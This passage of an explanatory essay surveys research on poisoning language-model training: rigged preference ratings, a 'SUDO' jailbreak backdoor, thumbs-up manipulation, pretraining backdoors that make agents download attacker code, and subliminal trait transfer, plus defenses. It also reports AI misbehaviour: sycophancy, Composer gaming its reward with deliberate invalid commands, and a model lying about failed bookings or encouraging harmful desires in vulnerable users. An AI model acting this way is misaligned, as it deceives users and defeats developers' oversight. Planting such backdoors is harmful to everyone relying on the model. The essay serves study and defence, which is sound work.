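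Most developers connect ratings to scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The probability that raters choose A depends only on the gap between the scores, A's minus B's. Raters choose A half the time when the gap is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded ratings as probable as possible. If raters chose A $n_A$ times and B $n_B$ times, the best-fitting gap is $\log(n_A/n_B)$.

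Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of the second stage:

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. Another common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is meant to produce the same result but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

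### Twelve ratings out of 100,000

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, and only 20 of them concern treatments for a rare disease. In all 20, answer A recommends one drug and answer B another. An attacker supplies 12 of these comparisons and always prefers A, while eight honest raters supply the rest and all prefer B. The attacker supplied 0.012% of all comparisons but 60% of those on this topic, so the fitted gap is log(12/8) = 0.41 in favour of A.

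If the original model gave each answer half the time, the trained model gives A 60% of the time at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=5$ and 98% at $\beta=10$. A majority vote or a median among the 20 raters would also choose A. The other 99,980 comparisons don't correct the error because they aren't about these drugs, just as most honest clients had no pictures of Southwest planes.

Unlike the one in the example, a real reward model also generalises from comparisons on other topics. If answer A were rude or obviously dangerous, thousands of other comparisons would teach the model to score it lower. The attack therefore works best on questions that the rest of the data doesn't help to answer.

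The attacker also needs to be able to choose the topic. If the developer assigned comparisons at random, someone who rated 12 of the 100,000 would have about a 1 in 400 chance of getting even one on this topic. But many systems let raters choose. In a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, the same person wrote the prompt and rated the answers, and anyone who clicks thumbs-up in a chatbot has picked the subject of the conversation.

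### Why reading the ratings may not help

A developer who read all 20 comparisons would find that 12 people favour one drug and eight favour the other. Honest raters could have produced the same record, so the argument about the 100 clients applies here even though nothing is encrypted.

Disagreement between raters is a weak sign of bad faith because many prompts have several good answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. When a comparison forces raters to choose between two acceptable answers, an attacker can choose either without looking suspicious.

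Information about the rater might help more than the rating. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that the datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater. They usually leave out how long the rater had been working and what they had just read. A company may keep better records of its own raters, but without an identifier, nobody can tell whether the 12 ratings came from 12 people or one.

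### Experiments with poisoned ratings

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a rater who wants to plant a secret password that turns off a model's safety training. The rater adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The paper simulates this attack on Anthropic's dataset with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

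The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (about 212), the smaller reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to about 42% when the prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, accuracy did not fall. But the language model trained on the reward model's scores acquired the backdoor only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or 3% when the attack targeted a single topic, murder.

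One reason for the difference is that the attacker can't directly mislabel answers in the second stage, when the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts at this stage and doesn't check the ratings. They thought 5% was probably impractical for a real attacker.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 22 models trained with DPO. In one test, they poisoned 3% of the comparisons to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" Averaged over the four targets, the attack raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter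 model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Fu and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the logarithm of the rate of mentions rises in proportion to the poisoned share. They concluded that even a little poison can change a model dramatically, but the formula doesn't really support this. For the most vulnerable model, with Tesla as the target, it implies that poisoning 0.1% of the data multiplies a very low rate by only about 1.2. The formula is also a rough guide, since with 3% of the data poisoned it predicts mentions in about 6% of answers, whereas the main test measured an increase of 65 percentage points.

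Another of their results matters more to developers who hope to find triggers by searching the data. They taught models to be unhelpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. One model's helpfulness score fell from 63 to 27 for those years, and to 28 for 2026, which had never appeared in training.

### Poisoning through the thumbs-up button

The attackers in these experiments could edit prompts or answers in the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker had only an ordinary user's chat window and buttons for approval and disapproval.

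Since such a user can't write the model's answers, the attack starts by getting the model to produce the falsehood itself.

1. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin. On heads, it should say that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that no such species exists.
2. The attacker adds the question "What is a Wag?"
3. If the model gives the false answer, the attacker clicks thumbs-up. If it gives the true one, the attacker clicks thumbs-down.
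4. The developer later trains on these reactions together with everyone else's.

In tests of the coin-flip prompt, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, so the trick works on a much stronger model than those the researchers trained. The training experiments mainly used a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned. The table shows how often the model later chose the attacker's answer from two options, and how often it wrote that answer to an open question.

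| What the attacker taught | Chosen from two options | Written in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The formula for the second stage may explain why only the insecure code appeared in open answers. Training multiplies the original model's probability of giving an answer. Programmers often skip this security check, so the model already had some tendency to do the same. If the original model would almost never say unprompted that a wag is an animal, even a large multiplier leaves the probability small. Even with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, invented facts or false news appeared in only 16% of open answers.

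Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. When they mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest this happens because the poisoned examples push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones push it in unrelated directions. When a federated model is near convergence, honest updates fail to cancel a backdoor for much the same reason.

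These results come from small models and depended heavily on the training method. Most of the tests used KTO, which is designed for separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, the model chose the false answer about the invented animal only about 11% of the time, far below the 65% with KTO, and wrote it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues nonetheless call the effects comparable.

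*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also finds that changing what a model prefers is easier than changing what it writes. The researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make models criticise AI when a prompt touched on a related subject. Both models they tested then did so more often on new prompts, but the researchers conclude from the success rates that the learned preference carries over only partly to the models' written answers.

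The attacker's access matters too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can reverse labels in an existing dataset, and cites theoretical work showing that one who can only add comparisons may need many of them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that there are no ratings to poison if a program scores the answers instead, for instance by checking a calculation. However, Blagoev and colleagues poisoned this kind of training through the answers themselves.

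### When most raters make the same mistake

Human feedback can mislead a developer even when every rater is sincere. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear) in check.

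OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. The testing therefore relied partly on the same kind of signal that had caused the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

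Shapira and colleagues explain how raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong tendency to agree in the trained model. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The reward gap is then log(55/45), or 0.20. If the original model agreed 20% of the time, it agrees 65% of the time after training with $\beta=10$. The effect is much smaller if the original model almost never agreed, because training multiplies the model's existing tendency to agree.

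If 55% of raters prefer the flattering answer, collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the preference gap is the same with a million raters as with a hundred. Robust aggregation doesn't help either, because the median rater prefers the flattering answer and a rule that removes outliers is more likely to remove the raters who objected. The median, Krum and similar rules limit the damage from a minority that differs from everyone else by treating whatever most contributors have in common as correct.

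Working conditions could also give raters a shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to reward different answers, such as more emotionally validating ones. If many raters at one contractor work under the same strain, their errors would not average out, and their high agreement would look like good quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet measured the effect.

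### Learning to please the users who can be misled

An error shared by only a few raters can still shape a model's behaviour if the model can recognise those raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs. When only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

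These 2% of users have influence like the attacker with 12 of 20 ratings, because they supply all the feedback on conversations with people like themselves. Taking the median rating wouldn't limit their influence, since no one else rates those conversations. Williams and colleagues compare the result to an unintentional backdoor triggered by the user's personality. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

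The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to add conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

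The users were language models following the researchers' instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. The vulnerable users' background information also described them as gullible or dependent, which made them easier to recognise, although the researchers found that the result didn't depend on this description. Paid raters should be harder to exploit this way, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

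### Products that train on their users every day

OpenAI's update was a single release that people could examine for a few days. Some products now train on users' reactions continually. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Composer, can release a new version of the agent as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

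1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' reactions into reward signals and trains the model on them.
3. It runs automatic tests to check that the new version hasn't become noticeably worse.
4. If the tests go well, it releases the new version and starts again.

The company can measure what users do as well as what they say. In one comparison, the trained version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

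Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to exploit the reward. The training system discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on purpose when a task was likely to go badly. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the agent's behaviour and changed the reward before the agent's editing rate collapsed.

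They argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, since people who need working code will complain. The argument is convincing for faults that users notice. But the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment runs, and a user who doesn't notice the missing security check has no reason to delete it. Cursor's measure of whether an edit survives would count such code as a success.

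Jackson and colleagues don't discuss users who give false feedback on purpose. The large batches should dilute an attacker's feedback on common tasks, but someone who targets an obscure software library might supply most of the feedback about it. A five-hour cycle would also let the attacker test each new version and adjust the attack several times a day. Fast releases also help the developer, who can replace a bad version within hours of discovering the fault.

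Other developers can now build similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software that feeds requests, responses and users' decisions to accept or reject those responses directly into training.

### Can a better rule combine the ratings?

One approach limits how much false ratings can change the training. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) presents methods with guarantees that bound how far the resulting model falls short of the best possible overall performance when an attacker has corrupted a known fraction of the comparisons. A model can come very close to that performance and still get a topic completely wrong if the topic makes up only 0.02% of the data.

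Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead remove the comparisons that could do the most damage. They describe each answer by a list of features, $\psi$. In the simplified models they analyse, reversing a label always shifts the training gradient by the same amount, whose size is

$$s=\beta\,\|\psi(A)-\psi(B)\|$$

In DPO, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is pulled towards the original model, the reverse of its role in the formula for the second stage. Since $s$ doesn't depend on which answer the rater preferred, the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. If the developer expects at most $K$ false labels, it discards the $K$ comparisons with the largest values of $s$, which are those between the most different answers. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

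This works best when the attacker has reversed the most influential labels. Otherwise, the developer loses honest ratings and leaves the false ones in place. In the example with 12 false ratings, the developer would discard the 12 comparisons with the most dissimilar answers anywhere in the data, and those may have nothing to do with the rare disease. The developer also has to guess $K$. Methods designed for random mistakes are weaker still against deliberately false labels. One of them, rDPO, reduced the average damage in Fu and colleagues' tests only from 30.0 to 28.6 points.

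Another approach tries to remove the incentive to give false ratings. Standard training already contains a voting rule, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved. When raters want different things, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours:

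| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five prefer blue to everything else. If two of those three falsely put red last, red drops to 5 points and blue wins. Each false ranking looks like an ordinary opinion about colours.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by lying. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up providing only $1/k$ of the average benefit that the best model would have provided. The proof uses a voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. They also showed that under one existing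 method, which doesn't guard against lying, a single dishonest rater could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference that affects nobody's benefit.

Their compromise fits a separate reward model to each rater, takes the median of each parameter and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Lying then gains a rater little, provided that rewards are simple sums of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the method falls short of the best result by at most

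$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each rater. With ten features and 100 raters, the first term is 0.32. The second term falls to the same size only when each rater has supplied a million comparisons. This is an upper bound, and the method may need far fewer in practice, but it certainly needs to know who made each rating.

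A median isn't strategyproof in every setting. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies raters who give feedback over many rounds. Those whose honest opinions are far from the middle have no influence on the median, so they gain by reporting something closer to it. The resulting error can keep adding up as long as training continues.

### What robustness costs a minority

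Suppose ten of 100 raters use screen readers and want answers to describe any pictures in words. They give this feature a weight of 5, and the other 90 give it a weight of 0. The average weight is 0.5, so a model trained on the average learns to describe pictures a little more often. The median is 0, so using it would leave the ten raters with no effect. Using the median would also remove the influence of ten attackers trying to insert advertisements, which would be the right outcome.

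Ordinary training can also fail a minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Borda-like averaging can smooth away rare but important preferences, leave a large group dissatisfied, and reward people who rate strategically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the standard formula assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences. It leaves open whether developers should aim for the average preference, a robust combination, or separate models for individuals or groups.

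A separate reward model for people who use screen readers would keep the other 90 raters from outweighing their preferences. But it would learn from only ten people, so an attacker who opened 11 accounts and claimed to use a screen reader would control most of the accounts it learns from.

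## Is training data safe once the developer can read it?

A developer who reads a disputed rating may still not know whether the rater was honest. Malicious instructions in pretraining text should be easier to recognize, because the text isn't encrypted and a developer who opens the document can read them. But pretraining uses trillions of words, so the chance of finding the malicious documents depends on how many an attacker needs.

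### About 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

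The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, while 100 were too few. Larger models usually train on more text, and the 13-billion-parameter models had more than 20 times as much clean text as the standard 600-million-parameter ones. The extra clean text did not make the largest models harder to attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models.

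Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the backdoor worked.

But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, a backdoor that made the model switch languages weakened slowly as the model trained on more clean text.

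### A backdoor that survives post-training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through every stage of training. They built agents that turn a user's request into commands for the user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model.

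1. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of it, or about 500,000 short documents.
2. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples of commands, general instructions and safe answers.
3. They trained it on clean safety preferences with DPO.
4. They used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.
5. They gave the finished agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each.

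They compared two triggers. One was a file path containing a particular company's name, which some users would type anyway. The other was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The table gives the average of three training runs for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, per attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, per attempt |
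|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. It is relevant to an attacker who needs to break into one computer among many. The relevant figure for a single user making a single request is 50.9%.

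The rare trigger was much weaker, and it worked on only a few kinds of request. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a 1.8% chance per attempt would produce at least one success in 32 attempts for about 44% of requests. Only 10.5% of requests had a success, so the successes must have clustered on certain requests.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's any-of-32 rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning it averaged 30%, probably because the model had not yet learned the conversation format the researchers used to test it. A developer who tested the model at that stage could underestimate the danger.

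Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on ordinary command-line requests.

The results are less clear at lower rates of poisoning. The lowest rate at which a finished agent still ran the malicious command was 0.0005% of the text, or 2,500 documents. At that rate, the largest model with the rare trigger ran the command at least once in 32 attempts 1.4% of the time. But this came from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents gave only 0.8%. All five runs with 250 documents gave 0%, including one with the largest model and the ordinary trigger. So 250 documents were enough to teach gibberish but too few for this backdoor.

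Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the models they tested, because attack success rose with size in all their main comparisons. That is plausible, but the trend is based on three model sizes, and success varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% across the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters with the ordinary trigger.

### Getting the documents into the training text

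An attacker also has to get the poison past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a malicious comment on a web page would reach a model. They simulated the comments on archived pages to avoid posting on real sites.

About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed a set of filters used for an open language model. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

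$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated commenting could manage. Placing 500,000 documents, as in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, would take about 385 million attempts. Choosing pages carefully could reduce the number of attempts, but the filters make the larger attack much harder.

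Graf and colleagues also found that post-training weakened their poison, especially in larger models. They taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning cut that gap to 2.6 points. In a model with 65 million parameters, it cut the gap from 18.6 points to 7.4.

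This is the opposite of the trend with size that Hu and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies tested different behaviours. A preference between two companies has no trigger, so it affects the everyday answers that post-training reshapes. Clean post-training examples are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, just as honest clients rarely had pictures of Southwest planes. But the studies also used different models and measures, so neither shows how pretraining poison in general would fare in a frontier model.

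### Does the number or the share of poisoned documents matter?

If an attack's success depends on the share of the training text that is poisoned, a larger corpus is harder to poison. Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take about 50 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus doesn't add to the attacker's work, but it gives the developer more text to search.

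Most direct tests suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the number and the share separately in 161 fine-tuning runs and found that the number determined whether a backdoor took hold. No backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Other studies reported a share without varying the amount of clean data, so their results fit either explanation. For example, Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 5% of human preference comparisons was about 2,100 comparisons.

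The number that works depends on the attack, however. It was 250 for gibberish, at least 750 for a hidden command taught in fine-tuning, and far more for a command that had to survive post-training. Neither explanation fits one result from Hu and colleagues. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.025% of its text, reached 20.8% with the rare trigger. The same size of model averaged 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the share.

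All these shares are far smaller than the 0.5% to 1% of clients that Wang and colleagues' attacks on rare inputs needed in federated learning, but a share of clients and a share of text measure different things. A client can train on its poisoned examples several times before it sends an update, and can do so again whenever the server selects it. An attacker who controls the client's software can also scale the update. Someone who posts a web page controls neither how often the model trains on it nor how much the model changes in response.

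The poisoned share of the training text can also understate how often a model trains on poisoned text. Hu and colleagues' pretraining runs each had about 122,000 steps, with roughly 786,000 tokens per step. The 2,500 poisoned documents made up 0.0005% of the tokens, but if they were scattered at random, about 2% of the steps included one.

Counting examples makes the two fields easier to compare. Ye and colleagues weakened a jointly trained model's refusals with only 1,500 harmful examples, about the same number as in the successful attacks on ordinary fine-tuning. Measured by share of clients, the attack sounds far larger than someone on the open web could manage, because the three malicious clients that held those examples made up 30% of the total.

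### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who searches for harmful documents assumes that harmful training data will have harmful content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception, called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
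2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists.
5. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same model. A likely reason is that the instruction to love owls also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same parameters can learn to imitate those choices through a similar internal change, which also makes it love owls. In a different model, the same numbers have no such connection to owls.

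van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, a student based on the Qwen model named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Students became less likely to name some other targets, such as elephants, and a third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

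In one test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists of numbers from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would correctly pick out the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person reading the lists would be unlikely to do better.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of a small adapter. It also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions it had trained on, but in 13% without them, close to the 9% of an untrained model.

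The requirement of a shared starting model protects a developer from most outsiders. It gives less protection when a laboratory trains one copy of a model on another copy's answers, a common source of training data.

### Filters that know what to look for

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to more realistic data and removed the need for the teacher and student to share a starting model. Their teacher model had a hidden preference for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom while it wrote short answers to everyday instructions. The researchers deleted every answer in which keyword searches or another language model detected the target of that preference. Student models from several families still picked up the preference, including GPT-4.1 trained on text from Google's Gemma 3.

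The researchers then tried to filter out the poisoned examples. One filter, a language model given the target, the attack method and the identity of the model that wrote the text, caught at most 5.8% of them. The filters generally flagged poisoned text about as often as clean text. They did catch every example of a standard backdoor that relied on an unusual word, so the low detection rate wasn't simply due to bad filters.

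GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers after the best-informed filter was applied to the data, and in 80% after the researchers instead removed a tenth of the data at random. For the United Kingdom, the figures were 56% and 50%. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the effect for most targets but didn't reliably remove it. The preference seems to lie in small choices of wording spread over thousands of harmless answers, so there may be no particular example for a filter to catch.

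The attack needs a large share of the dataset to be poisoned, however. All the examples in the main datasets came from the poisoned teacher. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack is therefore less of a danger through scattered web comments than to a developer who buys or downloads a whole fine-tuning dataset. The researchers did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything.

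Adding clean data can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael while instructed to answer in German. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts.

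They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly links German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the student shows this fraction of the teacher's trait when it sees the name:

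$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is to train the model to link German to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned lists and $q=1$, $L$ is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean lists.

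The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. When the researchers trained models to give outdated names for birds, adding current bird names made the models much more likely to adopt a 19th-century persona in response to the trigger. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless. The researchers mostly fine-tuned two small language models, and nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

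### What a developer can still do with readable data

Filters that miss the subtlest attacks still stop cruder ones, and a developer with plenty of text can filter aggressively. Discarding 1% of a billion web pages means losing 10 million, most of them harmless, but this will hardly affect the model. The developer has to check which pages are removed, because the filter may flag text in a small language or about an unusual subject, just as Krum flagged rare photographs.

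A filter also has to catch nearly everything when the attacker needs only a few documents. If 250 are enough, an attacker who plants 2,500 can succeed even if the filter removes 90% of them. Knowing where the text came from can help. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that strangers have added.

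A developer who knows the source of every example can also discard a whole dataset or supplier without working out which examples are bad. This could work against the attack by Draganov and colleagues, which judging examples one at a time fails to stop. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything they train on. It focuses mainly on the risk of a future model being secretly loyal to one person. The record would make it harder for an insider to add data unnoticed, and investigators could use it when auditing the finished model.

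Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect the data with newer methods. In the agent study, every successful attack used the same download address. A developer who caught one agent using that address could search the training text for it, then look for other documents from the same sources. Such a search would not have found the hidden preferences in the number lists, because the lists never mentioned the trait.

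Deleting poisoned documents protects the next model but doesn't change one already trained on them. The developer may have to return to a copy saved before training reached those documents, which could mean starting again if they were scattered throughout the text. In federated learning with secure aggregation, the server can also return to an earlier copy of the model. But it can't leave out the attacker's updates when it repeats the later rounds, because it received them only as part of a sum.

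## What can a developer do without inspecting the signal?

A developer who can't tell which contributions are malicious can still limit how much each one changes the model, or look for damage afterwards. These methods don't require reading a client's data, but some don't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

### Capping each source's influence

Norm clipping limits how far one client can move the model in a round, but the server applies that limit to each account separately, so an attacker who controls ten accounts can move the model ten times as far. Opening many accounts to gain influence is called a Sybil attack.

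Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that an attacker may need only a few accounts to poison a model. In their experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, while the attacker's accounts held 1s labelled as 7s. With one attacker account, the finished model classified 36% of 1s as 7s, and with two, it classified 96% of them as 7s. Only one honest client had any 1s, so two accounts outweighed it, and the other nine honest clients did little to counter the attack.

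Their defence, FoolsGold, looks for accounts with similar updates, as Chen and colleagues' later method does.

1. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far, because a single round is too noisy to compare.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals $H_i$ and $H_j$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{H_i\cdot H_j}{\|H_i\|\,\|H_j\|}$$

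3. It reduces the score of a client that resembles a suspicious account but has no very close match of its own, since that client may be honest.
4. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, scales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

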